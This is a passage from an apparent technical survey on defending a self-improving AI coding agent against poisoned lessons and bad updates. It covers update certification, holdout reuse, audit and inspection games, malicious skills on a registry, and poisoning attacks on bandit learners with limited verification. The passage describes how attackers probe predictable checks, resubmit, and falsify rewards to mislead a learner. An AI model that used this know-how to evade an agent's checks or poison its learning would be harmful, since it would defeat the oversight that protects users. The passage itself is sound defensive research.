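where F is what the change adds to the overall success rate by fixing failures, z is the agent's failure rate, and R is the average size of the change in performance on tasks it used to solve. If an agent fails 20% of its tasks and R could be five percentage points, F must exceed 0.8 × 5 = 4 points. The change must therefore fix more than a fifth of the failures. The test has to leave extra room for sampling error. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to no more than the budget for the run, the guaranteed gains also add up, except with a probability no larger than that budget.

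This rule becomes harder to satisfy as the agent improves. At a failure rate of 5%, the deduction for possible losses would be 4.75 points, so a change would have to fix more than 95% of the remaining failures. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that deducts only each candidate's measured losses. Some changes that fail the first rule can pass this one, but small gains still need a lot of evidence. In the worst case, halving the gap between the agent's score and a perfect one doubles the minimum number of test runs.

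An experiment on data-science programming problems shows how much a strict test can miss. The researchers generated 288 changes and tested them on 48 tasks in each of four settings. Only two passed. On separate tasks, about 95 appeared to meet the target, although the uncertainty was large. Further runs confirmed that one rejected change improved the success rate on those tasks by at least 5.6 points. It had failed because 48 tasks were too few to show its benefit with enough confidence. This is a reason for an agent with a fixed checking budget to run long tests on a few promising changes instead of short tests on many.

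*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents BranchCert, a method that needs less evidence when several candidates compete to replace the same version. It runs all the candidates through the tasks in one shared random order, so it scores the current version only once per task. It stops as soon as it can identify a good enough candidate or rule them all out. It also uses scores from earlier rounds to predict the new ones, and bad predictions make the test longer but no less safe.

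BranchCert shares one error budget across rounds, but its guarantee covers only the fixed set of tasks on which it compares the candidates. In six recorded loops where a model rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert decided every round correctly after reading an average of 19.4% of the possible scores. A version that assumed the worst about every unread score needed 39.9%.

### Using the same test tasks again

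A fixed set of test tasks becomes less reliable each time an agent uses it to choose an update. Suppose 20 versions of an agent would each solve 60% of all possible tasks, and the agent tries them on the same 100. The best of the 20 will score about 69% on average, just by luck. If the agent builds its next 20 versions from that one, they will inherit whatever happened to suit those 100 tasks.

When someone fixes the list of candidates in advance, a stricter threshold can correct for their number. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why this fails when earlier results shape later candidates. The usual guarantee assumes that a candidate doesn't depend on the test data, but a candidate built from earlier test scores does. Wu and colleagues' guarantee fails for the same reason if an agent counts old results as new evidence.

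Dwork and colleagues showed the effect using random data, where no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. They had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 attributes. They kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. Its accuracy on the test set was over 63%.

They also proposed a remedy, Thresholdout, which controls the developer's access to the test data. If a candidate's training and test scores are close, Thresholdout returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. Each answer reveals little about the test set, so the set stays useful for many more questions. In the same experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

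The coding assistant has a simpler option, because users bring it new tasks every week. It can withhold some of these from learning and use them for the next round of tests. If it has only a fixed pool of tasks, it can draw a new random sample from the pool for each test. Wu and colleagues prove that this keeps their guarantee valid for performance on the pool, but the agent may still improve on the pool without improving on other tasks.

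### When the data or the aim changes

Fresh tasks help only if they resemble the ones the agent will face later. Feng and colleagues simulated software whose proposed updates were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. Their error-controlled rule approved some of these updates while they were better. By the end, both accuracy measures were about 0.63, compared with 0.77 for software that never changed. When conditions changed but the ranking of the versions stayed the same, the rule still controlled errors.

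*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) describes a method for adapting the approval rule. The method gives more weight to approval strategies, ranging from cautious to quick, that have done well on recent data. The software can also decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty. If the data change by no more than a known amount each period, the method's average loss stays below that penalty plus a small margin. In simulations, the method approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable and declined to predict more often when they changed sharply. A coding agent could similarly hand a task to a person when its recent lessons stop working.

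Changing the aim creates a similar problem even if the tasks stay the same. An update that passed because it made fixes faster may also have made them less reliable, and the old test would not show this. If the team decides that reliability matters more, the assistant needs new tests of the updates it already has. It can't start a new error budget each time and keep the old lifetime guarantee. With a new 5% budget every quarter, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance in two years could reach 34% even if the quarters were independent.

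Cai and colleagues handle gradual change by subtracting the accumulated shift in the mix of tasks from the total gain guaranteed by the agent's approved updates. If that gain is small, even a modest shift can cancel it, so the agent would need to test itself again sooner.

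## How should checks be spread when an attacker knows the rule?

The checks themselves can also change conditions, since an adaptive attacker sends poisoned lessons where the agent doesn't check. The agent has to work out how an attacker would respond to each possible set of checking rates, then choose the set that leaves the attacker with the least to gain.

Game theorists call problems like this inspection games, or audit games when the checks are on records or claims. They date back to at least the 1960s, and arms control was one of their first uses. In a common version, the defender first commits to checking rates. The attacker then picks the best response, knowing the rates but not which items the defender will check.

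### Making targets equally attractive

Suppose an agent receives three lessons a day and can check one. An attacker can poison any one of them. The attacker gains 10 from an unchecked poisoned lesson of the first kind, 4 from one of the second kind and 1 from one of the third. The attacker gains nothing if the agent checks the poisoned lesson.

| Checking rates for the lessons worth 10, 4 and 1 | Attacker's best target | Attacker's average gain |
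|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | the lesson worth 4 | 4 |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | the lesson worth 10 | 6.67 |
| 67%, 27%, 7% (proportional to value) | the lesson worth 10 | 3.33 |
| 71%, 29%, 0% | the lesson worth 10 or the one worth 4 | 2.86 |

The last row is the best the agent can do. If f₁ and f₂ are the checking rates for the two more valuable lessons and v is the attacker's average gain, the rates solve

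10(1 − f₁) = 4(1 − f₂) = v, with f₁ + f₂ = 1.

This gives v = 1/(1/10 + 1/4) ≈ 2.86. If one target were more attractive to the attacker than the other, the agent could lower the attacker's gain by moving some checks to it.

The lesson worth 1 gets no checks because the attacker can gain 2.86 by targeting another lesson instead. Giving it 5% of the checks would raise the attacker's gain to 3, since the other two lessons would get fewer. It becomes worth checking only when the agent can run more than 1.65 checks a day.

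A rate of zero is right only if the agent knows what each lesson is worth to an attacker. If an attacker finds a way to make the third kind worth 5, they gain 5 every time, because that kind is never checked. An agent that is unsure of these values still needs the minimum checking rate that earlier sections recommended for every tier. This raises v slightly but helps the agent find out what the values are.

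The same calculation works for the coding assistant's 1,000 weekly lessons, of which ten could each destroy data that would take 2,000 hours to replace, 90 could each waste 20 hours and 900 could each waste one hour. If an attacker wants to waste as much time as possible, the equalised rates for 100 checks are about 99.95% for the first group, 95% for the second and 0.5% for the third. One poisoned lesson would then waste about an hour on average, whichever group the attacker chose. If 10% of every group were checked instead, a poisoned lesson from the first group would waste 1,800 hours on average.

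Most of that improvement comes from the first ten checks. If the assistant checked only the ten scripts, an attack could waste at most 20 hours. Each further check on the 20-hour lessons would lower that maximum by 0.22 hours, whereas a check on an ordinary web lesson was worth 0.9 hours in an earlier example. Unless the assistant expects more than four attacks a week, it should probably check every script and use the other 90 checks against honest mistakes.

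Checking only the items that look most important can fail badly when the attacker influences how important they look. In proof-of-learning, a scheme for showing that someone did the work of training a model, checking only the largest updates proved exploitable.

### Adding a punishment

Checks are more effective when a caught attacker loses something. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models a hospital that wants to stop employees from looking at patients' records without a good reason. The hospital can audit one of *n* possible violations. It chooses the probability of auditing each and a fine *x* for anyone it catches. The fine lowers the hospital's payoff by *ax*, where *a* is a constant, even if no one is caught, because harsh punishment makes employees fearful.

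Blocki and colleagues prove that, except in some special cases, each target in the best plan with a fine is either as attractive to the attacker as the one attacked or gets no audits. The small example has the same pattern. Finding the best plan is harder, because the fine is multiplied by the audit probabilities and the problem can have several local optima. Their algorithm can find, in a reasonable time, a plan as close to the best as the auditor wants.

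In the example with three lessons, a fine of 5 would change the best checking rates to about 61%, 35% and 3%, and would cut the attacker's gain from 2.86 to 0.81. A fine of 8, with rates of 5/9, 1/3 and 1/9, would cut the gain to zero. The lesson worth 1 then gets one check in nine because, with the other two unprofitable, it would otherwise be the attacker's best target. If the attacker's gain is the agent's loss, a fine of 8 is better than no fine as long as the agent loses less than 2.86 by maintaining it.

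*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) extends the model to several auditors, each able to audit only some targets, as when managers review only their own staff. The checking rates for any group of targets can't add up to more than the number of auditors who can check anything in that group. If only one engineer can review the assistant's ten dangerous scripts and has time for five, the average checking rate for scripts is at most 50%, however many automated checks go unused. The paper also lets the fine differ between targets, and its reformulation solved some audit games up to three times as fast.

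### When many people cheat at once

When an auditor faces many people, the number who cheat also affects how thinly the audits are spread. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study people who report something about themselves to get a payment, such as a benefit or a loan. The auditor announces an audit rate for each possible claim. When the rates allow more than one stable outcome, the paper assumes people settle on the one that is worst for the auditor.

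In the paper's example, half the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2, and anyone caught falsely claiming the higher payment loses 4. An applicant who qualifies for 1 gains by lying if 2 − 4f is more than 1, where f is the audit rate for the higher claim, so lying is worthwhile whenever f is below 25%. Just above 25%, everyone tells the truth and the auditor's utility is about 1.9. At exactly 25%, these applicants do equally well by lying or telling the truth, and in the worst case the auditor's utility is 0.25. An auditor should therefore aim slightly above the break-even rate. With more kinds of claim, the near-optimal rates again make false claims about equally attractive, and the auditor doesn't check claims too small to be worth faking.

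A limited budget makes the worst case harder to avoid. Suppose 1,000 people apply under these terms and the auditor can do 200 audits. If everyone is honest, 500 people claim the higher payment and the auditor can check 40% of them, which is enough to make lying unprofitable. If all 1,000 claim it, the auditor can check only 20%, and lying becomes profitable. Das and colleagues show that with 250 audits or fewer, no way of allocating them rules out the outcome where everyone claims the higher payment. Similarly, if many publishers label their skills "low risk" to avoid checks, an agent could end up checking a smaller share of those labels.

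The paper also proves that an auditor who pays for each audit gains nothing by waiting to see the reports before setting the audit rates. This holds if no single person can noticeably change the overall pattern of reports, if a caught liar loses at least as much as the lie would have brought in, and if penalties rise no faster, in proportion, than payments. Lessons from the open web don't meet the first two conditions, because one attacker can submit hundreds of lessons and an anonymous publisher may lose almost nothing if caught. So the result doesn't justify an agent ignoring a sudden surge of similar lessons.

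### When the attacker can count the checks

An attacker who sees the agent make its checks may know when the budget has run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends a classic model in which an inspector can make only a few visits over a longer period and the other side can count them. The game ends if the inspector catches a violation.

Suppose the inspector has one visit in ten days, and the violator gains 1 if a violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If the inspector picks the day at random, the violator can wait for the visit and then violate. The visit has a 90% chance of coming in the first nine days, which leaves the tenth day free, so waiting gains the violator 0.9 on average.

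Under the best plan, the inspector holds the visit back a little more often. The inspector visits on the first day with probability 1/11. As long as the visit remains unused, the probability rises to 1/10 on the second day, 1/9 on the third and so on, up to 1/3 on the ninth. If the visit is still unused on the last day, the inspector always makes it then. The chance of this is 18% instead of 10%, and the violator's gain falls to 9/11, or about 0.82.

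If being caught carries no penalty, von Stengel's formula reduces to ordinary random sampling, and a violator gains nothing by counting the inspector's visits. The best inspection plan also doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This helps an agent, which usually doesn't know whether the lessons it left unchecked were bad.

An inspector who can commit to the plan in advance does even better, because the violator then follows the rules as long as any visits remain. This is a reason for an agent to have a program set the checking rates and keep to them, rather than decide case by case. But the model assumes that a violator who is caught can't try again.

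### The dispute over profiling

The best-known argument about predictable checks concerns airports. In 1999 the US began using a system called CAPS to choose airline passengers for extra searches according to a secret profile. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that this made airports less secure than random searches would. Passengers could still tell whether they had been searched, so a terrorist group could send members on harmless trips until it found one whom the system never picked, then use that person for the attack.

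Their example assumes that an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. Under random selection, everyone faces an 8% chance of a search. If the airport instead selects 6% by profile and 2% at random, a traveller who knows that the profile doesn't flag them faces only a 2% chance. The example also assumes that a thorough search stops 75% of attackers and basic screening stops 25%. Random selection would then stop 29% of attackers, while the combination would stop 26% of those who had learned to avoid the profile. In simulations with several assumed profiles, CAPS did worse than random selection once the attacker had made four trips without being flagged.

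This three-point loss is small because random searches at 8% catch few people. The profile's advantage over random searches could be much larger against attackers who don't test it. On the same assumptions, a profile that flags half of these attackers stops 51% of their attacks. With these figures, random selection is better overall only if at least 88% of attackers have learned to avoid the profile. The argument shows that a profile loses its value against someone who can test it, but not that profiles are worse in general.

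Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that a test trip can also discourage an attacker. In their example, basic screening stops 20% of attackers, a thorough search stops 85%, and the profile has a 60% chance of flagging a particular terrorist. Without a test trip, the terrorist succeeds with probability

0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 41%.

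Suppose the terrorist gives up if the chance of success is below 25%. A terrorist flagged on a test trip has only a 15% chance and so stays home. One who wasn't flagged goes ahead and succeeds 80% of the time. Since the chance of not being flagged is 40%, the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 0.4 × 0.80 = 32%.

This assumes that the attacker has no replacement and minds failing. If the group can keep sending new people until the profile fails to flag one, the chance of success rises to 80%. Martonosi and Barnett doubt that real groups have so many members, or that the authorities would miss every connection between them. Someone who writes lessons for an agent doesn't face these limits. They can create a new account in minutes and a harmless test lesson in less, and they won't go to prison if the agent rejects it. The pessimists' assumptions about repeated attempts therefore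 fit agents better than airports.

The two papers agree that better basic screening would help. Chakrabarti and Strauss raised the share of attackers that it stops from 25% to 40%, which raised the total under random selection from 29% to 42.8%. The profile would have gained about as much, even against attackers who had learned to avoid it. Martonosi and Barnett explain why with a simple approximation for the chance of stopping an attacker:

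b + Ce,

where b is the chance that basic screening stops the attacker, C is the chance that the profile flags them and e is how much a thorough search adds. With their rough guesses of b = 20%, C = 50% and e = 30%, the total is 35%. Raising it to 40% takes an increase of 5 percentage points in b, 10 in e or nearly 17 in C.

Deterrence could double the benefit of that 5-point gain. If the minimum chance of success that attackers will accept is equally likely to be anywhere between 25% and 75%, the gain lowers the overall chance of a successful attack from 52% to 42%. Martonosi and Barnett decline to give policy advice based on these results because nobody knows the real numbers.

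For an agent, the equivalent of basic screening is whatever checks it runs on every lesson. A better screen helps against hidden instructions but does little against plain falsehoods, which Karunanidhi's screen never caught. For falsehoods, the closest equivalent to better screening may be to limit what any unchecked lesson can do, for example by preventing it from triggering a payment or deleting a file.

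### Should checks follow the square root of risk?

*Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (Press, 2009) makes a different case against heavy profiling. Suppose exactly one person in a population is dangerous, and the probability that it is person i is pᵢ. Checkpoints pick people at random, choosing person i with probability qᵢ each time, and keep no record of whom they have searched. If person i is the dangerous one, finding them takes 1/qᵢ searches on average. The overall average is therefore the sum of pᵢ/qᵢ over everyone in the population.

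Searching people in proportion to their risk makes every term equal to 1, so the average equals the size of the population. Ignoring risk gives the same average. The average is lowest when qᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ. According to Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone with nine times the average risk should get three times as many screenings. Stronger profiling wastes effort because the same innocent people are searched repeatedly.

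The rule assumes that people pass through checkpoints repeatedly and that nobody remembers earlier searches. An agent that decides once about each new lesson, and knows which ones it has checked, doesn't meet this assumption. Suppose exactly one of 100 lessons is bad, and ten of them are nine times as likely as the others to be the one. The average number of checks needed to find it is:

| Method | Checks needed, on average |
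|---|---|
| Random draws with repeats, equal rates | 100 |
| Random draws with repeats, proportional to risk | 100 |
| Random draws with repeats, proportional to the square root of risk | 80 |
| Each lesson at most once, in random order | 50.5 |
| Each lesson at most once, riskiest first | 30.5 |

Press acknowledges that checking everyone once, in order of risk, is faster, and calls it the choice of an omnipotent authoritarian government. For an agent sorting a list of lessons, that order is sensible. *Sqrt-biased sampling*, a Graduate Descent blog post that derives the rule, also notes that a method with memory can beat it.

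The rule may be useful for sources, which an agent has to check repeatedly because they keep sending new lessons. If source i is the bad one with probability pᵢ, and each check of it would then reveal the problem with probability sᵢ, the best rate for checking it is proportional to the square root of pᵢ/sᵢ. Suppose two websites are equally likely to be the bad one. All of the first site's lessons would be wrong if it were bad, but only one in nine of the second's would be. The agent should then check the second site three times as often, because each check of it is less likely to reveal a problem. Even for sources, an agent that updates its estimates after each check should do better than one that draws from fixed rates.

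None of this covers an attacker who knows the rule. Press's model assumes that the risks stay the same whatever the checkpoints do, so his result supports spreading checks more widely but doesn't show how to respond when an attacker recruits someone with a low rating.

### Attackers who can try again

A high checking rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. If the agent checks 90% of lessons and its checks never err, each poisoned lesson has a 10% chance of getting through. If an attacker submits ten, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%.

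| Checking rate | One try | Ten tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Checking everything isn't enough either if the checks sometimes fail. The unanimous vote in EDV passed 12% of bad lessons. If its mistakes on different lessons were independent, an attacker who sent ten bad lessons would have a 72% chance of getting at least one past it.

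A penalty can make further tries unprofitable. If the agent checks at rate f, and the attacker gains w from a successful lesson and loses x when caught, each try is worth (1 − f)w − fx on average. The agent therefore deters the attacker only if f is at least w/(w + x). At a checking rate of 10%, the penalty would have to be nine times the gain. If the gain is 100 and the only penalty is losing an account that costs 1 to replace, the rate would have to be 99%. A forfeitable deposit of 100 would lower it to 50%.

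Public skill registries have made it easy for attackers to try again. VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills* reports that in early 2026 anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. By its count, researchers had traced 1,184 malicious packages to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. ClawHub can ban abusive accounts, but an attacker with other accounts that are old enough can keep publishing.

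Repeated attempts can also expose the attacker. At a 90% checking rate, an attacker who sends ten poisoned lessons will have nine caught on average. If the agent can recognise that the lessons come from the same person and blocks everything related after the first catch, the attacker succeeds only if the first lesson goes unchecked. The chance that at least one poisoned lesson gets through then falls from 65% to 10%.

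Some evidence suggests that attempts are easy to link, at least for now. In *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting*, the security company Koi describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. The audit found 341 malicious skills, 335 of which seemed to belong to one campaign. A random check of 30 skills would have had about a 98% chance of finding at least one of those 335. Unit 42, a security research group, found a publisher who had put identical malicious code into most of its skills. But an attacker who expects the agent to look for copies can use a language model to write each one differently, so linking attempts by their wording probably won't work for long. It is harder to vary what the code does or which server it contacts.

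Where sources have a lasting identity and something to lose, the agent can check them less often by default and more often after signs of cheating. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models companies that run AI models for customers and put up a deposit, which they forfeit if an audit catches them cheating. In one example, making the audit rate respond to signs of cheating cut the baseline rate needed to keep a provider honest from 37% to 14.5%. With a stronger response, the baseline could fall to zero. A constant rate that ignored the provider's history couldn't keep it honest at all, because the deposit was too small. These savings require signals that the provider can't avoid and a provider that expects to stay in business, whereas an anonymous publisher can leave after one success.

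### What to keep secret

Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit rule, like a good cipher, should work even when everyone knows it. Equalised rates meet this standard because they are calculated for an attacker who knows them. The agent only needs to hide which lessons it will randomly pick to check.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that reports on itself in 12 rounds, of which an auditor checks four. When the company knew which rounds the auditor had drawn, it reported honestly in those and inflated its figures in the other eight, so the audits found no discrepancy. This strategy stopped working when the auditor drew from the same public distribution but kept the selected rounds private. If the company still inflated its figures in eight rounds, and auditing any of them always exposed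 it, it would escape detection only if all four audits fell on its four honest rounds, a 1 in 495 chance.

The benchmark also included an auditor who checks occasionally on a schedule, then every round after finding a suspicious gap. A company that knew the schedule never triggered the extra checks. Even an agent that reacts strongly to bad results therefore needs checks that its sources can't predict, because otherwise it may never see a bad result.

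A field experiment in Chile found something similar with real people. Every September the country bans sales of hake, a fish threatened by overfishing. For *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018) worked with the government to vary how often inspectors visited street markets and whether vendors could predict the visits. Vendors would hide illegal sales from officials, so the researchers sent people posing as shoppers to try to buy hake.

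Unpredictable visits reduced the availability of hake much more than visits on a regular schedule. More frequent visits backfired, because vendors learned the inspectors' routine sooner. They hid the fish, or kept it on ice and said they had caught it in August, when it was still legal. So a check can become less effective each time an attacker observes it. An agent could reduce this effect by varying what it tests as well as when.

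The agent should make the random draw that decides whether to check a lesson after the lesson arrives, when its author can no longer change or withdraw it. If an attacker could see that the agent had picked a lesson and then replace it before the check, even a 90% checking rate would catch nothing. Resubmitting the same lesson shouldn't trigger a new draw, because an attacker could then keep submitting it until the agent happened not to check it.

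A program should randomly select which lessons to check. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) recommends automating random selection instead of leaving it to individual guards, whose choices wouldn't really be random. It seems wise to be just as cautious about asking a language model to "pick ten lessons at random", especially when it has just read text that an attacker wrote. An ordinary random number generator whose settings are hidden from outsiders avoids the problem with almost no effort.

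Deciding how much to tell a source about a failed check is harder. When the scanner flags a skill as malicious, ClawHub's *Safety and Operations* page tells the publisher to download the scan results, fix the skill and upload a new version. Honest publishers need the results because scanners make mistakes, but the same results show an attacker what to change before the next upload. A registry could give full details to publishers with something to lose and have a person review repeated resubmissions from new accounts. The question is easier for an agent that reads the open web, because it owes websites no explanation for ignoring them.

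## How few checks can protect a learner from poisoned data?

When an agent compares many results, for example to learn which of two debugging tools works better, an attacker can lead it to the wrong conclusion by falsifying some of them. A fairly small number of verified results can prevent this, even if the attacker falsifies all the others.

The usual model is the bandit problem, named after slot machines. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K actions and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each action has a fixed average reward, which the learner doesn't know, and the learner sees a reward only for the action it picks. Its regret is

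R(T) = Tμ* − (expected total reward),

where μ* is the average reward of the best action. Regret measures how much the learner loses by not knowing the best action from the start.

Suppose the coding assistant uses one of two debugging tools on each of a million tasks. Tool A succeeds 90% of the time and tool B 50%. After each task, the assistant gets a report of success (worth 1) or failure (worth 0). Each use of B instead of A adds 0.4 to the assistant's regret on average.

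A standard method called UCB (upper confidence bound) scores each tool by adding its average reported reward to a bonus of √(8 ln t/n), where t is the current round and n is the number of times the learner has used the tool. It then picks the tool with the higher score. The bonus makes it retry tools it has rarely used. If no reports were poisoned, UCB would use tool B about 660 times in the million tasks, for a regret of about 260.

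### A few hundred false reports

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who sees each choice the learner makes and can change the reported result before the learner sees it. If the attacker reports every use of tool A as a failure, UCB soon stops choosing it. About 380 false reports are enough to raise the regret from about 260 to about 400,000. For a billion tasks, the attacker would need about 600.

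The attack needs so few false reports because a good learner quickly abandons an action that seems bad, which leaves few results to falsify. Rangi and colleagues prove that false reports on the order of log T are enough to ruin any learner whose regret normally grows like log T. They also prove that fewer can't ruin UCB. Once t is large enough, UCB has tried every action at least ln(t/2) times, whatever rewards it has seen, so an attacker who falsifies fewer reports can't keep the averages wrong.

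If the learner can check the true reward in any round it chooses, the number of checks it needs is also on the order of log T. It can't manage with fewer because an attacker could report every unverified result as a failure, so that only the verified results contain any information. After s checks, the chance of picking the wrong action is still at least about e^(−ks), where k is larger when the actions are easier to tell apart. To keep the number of wrong choices in T rounds to the order of log T, the learner must reduce this chance to about (log T)/T, which takes a number of checks proportional to log T.

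The simplest way to manage with that many checks is to verify every result until the learner is almost certain which action is best. The learner then uses only that action and ignores all later reports. If the assistant knew that the two tools' success rates differed by 40 percentage points, 87 verified results for each tool would keep its chance of choosing the wrong one below one in a million. Those 174 checks would protect a million tasks, and the attacker could falsify all the remaining reports without any effect.

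The number of checks needed rises steeply as the difference between the tools shrinks. The assistant would need about 2,800 checks for a difference of ten points and about 276,000 for a difference of one point.

### How Secure-UCB decides what to verify

A learner usually doesn't know the difference in advance. Secure-UCB, an algorithm by Rangi and colleagues, estimates it along the way:

1. It tries every action once and verifies each result.
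2. In each later round, it scores every action by the average of its verified rewards plus a bonus of √(400 ln T/n), where n counts only verified results. It picks the action with the highest score.
3. It makes a cautious estimate of the gap between the best action and the runner-up, using a low estimate for the best and a high one for the runner-up. If these overlap, it sets the gap to zero.
4. It verifies the result if the chosen action has at most 1,200 ln T/gap² verified results so far. When the estimated gap is zero, it always verifies.
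5. Otherwise it uses the action without a check and discards the reported reward.

(The paper also describes a rule for including some unverified rewards in the averages, but the listed procedure includes none.)

The bonus shrinks as n grows, because more evidence should make the learner more confident. If unverified reports counted towards n, an attacker could send a thousand false ones and make the learner confident in an average the attacker chose. When only verified results count, false reports change neither the averages nor the confidence.

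With high probability, the best action is the only one that ever passes the threshold in step 4. The learner therefore skips a check only when it is using the best action. The expected number of checks is at most a constant times the sum of (ln T)/gap² over the other actions, where an action's gap is its distance from the best action.

The constants are large, though. In the example with the two debugging tools, Secure-UCB would verify at least 100,000 results before it skipped its first check, compared with 174 for an assistant that knew the difference in advance. If the tools differed by only ten points, it would verify all million results. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version could probably use much smaller ones. But "log T checks" only describes how the number of checks grows, and that number can still far exceed an agent's budget.

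### What a fixed limit changes

Another theorem in the same paper seems to contradict all this. If the learner can make at most N checks and the attacker can falsify as much as they like, the worst-case regret is at least

cT√(K/N)

for some constant c. Without an attacker, the worst-case regret is on the order of √(KT), so the attacker makes it worse by a factor of about √(T/N). With 10,000 checks in a million rounds, that is a factor of ten. A full recovery would require N to grow in proportion to T, which is far more than log T.

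The two results make different assumptions about the gap. The log T result fixes the gap and lets the learner make as many checks as that gap requires. The theorem with the limit fixes N first and then uses the hardest gap for a learner with N checks, about 0.25√(K/N). With two tools and 10,000 checks, the tools' success rates differ by about a third of a percentage point. The learner can't tell them apart, so it uses the worse tool much of the time and loses a little each time.

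The number of checks an agent runs should depend on the smallest difference worth finding. If it doesn't mind losing ε per task, it needs on the order of K/ε² checks, ignoring a logarithmic factor. An agent that would accept a tool five points worse than the best has no reason to run the extra checks needed to separate tools one point apart.

Rangi and colleagues show that if each check counts as one unit of regret, the worst-case total of regret plus checks is at least on the order of T^(2/3) over T tasks. For a million tasks, that is about 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

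### When the attacker has a limit too

A real attacker may be able to falsify only some reports. Let C be the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards, so turning one success into a failure adds 1. Without checks, no learner can guarantee regret below the order of C.

Secure-BARBAR, another algorithm by Rangi and colleagues, uses a budget of B checks to improve on this. It divides the checks equally among the actions and uses them on the first results from each. Afterwards it learns from unverified reports, but it doesn't let an action's estimated reward move outside a band around the verified average. False reports can push the estimate to the edge of the band and no further. For a fixed number of actions and apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is on the order of

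min(C, T/√B),

plus the regret it would have without an attacker. With a million rounds and 10,000 checks, T/√B is 10,000, so the checks help only if C is larger than that. Four times as many checks would halve this figure.

The guarantee holds against a weaker attacker, who has to decide what to falsify before seeing which action the learner picks. An example is someone who posts fake reviews of both debugging tools without knowing which one the assistant will use. The constants are again a problem, because for two actions and a million rounds, the proof's formula would give a limit below T only with more than 10^15 checks, which is impossible. The result shows how the loss changes with the budget, but it doesn't predict how much any real agent would lose.

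Rangi and colleagues outline a similar guarantee against an attacker who does see each choice before attacking, but only for a learner that knows the attacker's budget, C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026), which studies a related problem without checks, makes the same assumption. An agent that reads public websites cannot know this budget.

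Shi (2026), in *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits*, extends verified rewards to teams. Each agent can recommend an action to the others and give a range for the action's value, based only on verified results. The others ignore recommendations whose range is too wide. Once the team has made on the order of K/gap² checks, times a logarithm, its regret no longer depends on how much the attacker falsifies. Shi also concludes that, in a team of N agents, falsification can do up to N times as much damage when agents share raw results as when they share totals. That seems doubtful, because agents that collect all of each other's results should end up with the same averages either way.

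Training can make a learner more robust without any checks. In the bandit experiments of *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025), standard learners lost more as the attacker's budget grew, while a model trained against simulated attackers learned to recover. It also held up against a stronger attacker than the one it had trained against. These results carry no guarantee, so an agent trained this way would still need some verified results to tell whether the training worked.

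### When an attacker watches the sample

Bandit algorithms verify the results of a learner's own choices. An agent that samples incoming lessons has a different problem if an attacker can see which ones it picks before deciding what to send next.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev (2019), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling*, showed that an attacker who sees which items have been sampled can make a random sample very unrepresentative. Every item still has the same chance of selection, but the attacker can choose later items so that the sampled ones differ systematically from the rest. In their example, the items are numbers and the sample ends up containing only the smallest ones in the stream, so its median is almost useless for estimating the median of the whole stream.

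The damage depends on what the agent wants to learn from the sample. Suppose it wants to estimate how common each of several properties is, such as "comes from a forum" or "longer than 50 words", and to be within ε of the truth on all of them with probability 1 − δ. If nobody reacts to the sample, the size it needs is proportional to

(d + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where d is the VC dimension of the set of properties. This is the largest number of items that the properties can divide in every possible way. For example, the properties "longer than x words", for all values of x, have a VC dimension of 1. They can include or exclude any single lesson, but given two lessons of different lengths, they can never pick out the shorter one alone. However many values of x there are, the sample can stay small.

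Against an attacker who watches, Ben-Eliezer and Yogev replace d with the logarithm of the number of properties. If the agent keeps a random sample of fixed size as the stream goes by, it is enough to keep

2(ln|R| + ln(2/δ))/ε²

items, where |R| is the number of properties. They also show that some growth with ln|R| is unavoidable. For estimates within ten percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula gives:

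| Number of properties | Sample size that is enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | 738 |
| 100 | 1,659 |
| 1 million | 3,501 |

An attacker gains little by watching the sample if the agent only wants to know the share of bad lessons, because that is a single property. The risk is greater when the agent searches the sample for patterns, such as which topics or sources the bad lessons come from. The agent can avoid the problem by hiding the sample until the stream has ended, because the attacker then has nothing to react to.

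Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call their most extreme attack "theoretical only" because the number of possible items has to grow exponentially with the length of the stream. A stream of 1,000 items would need about 10^301 possible values. That is unrealistic for a measurement, but a 70-word note written with a 20,000-word vocabulary has about that many possible forms. Even so, the attack would mislead only an agent that sorted its lessons on an equally fine scale.

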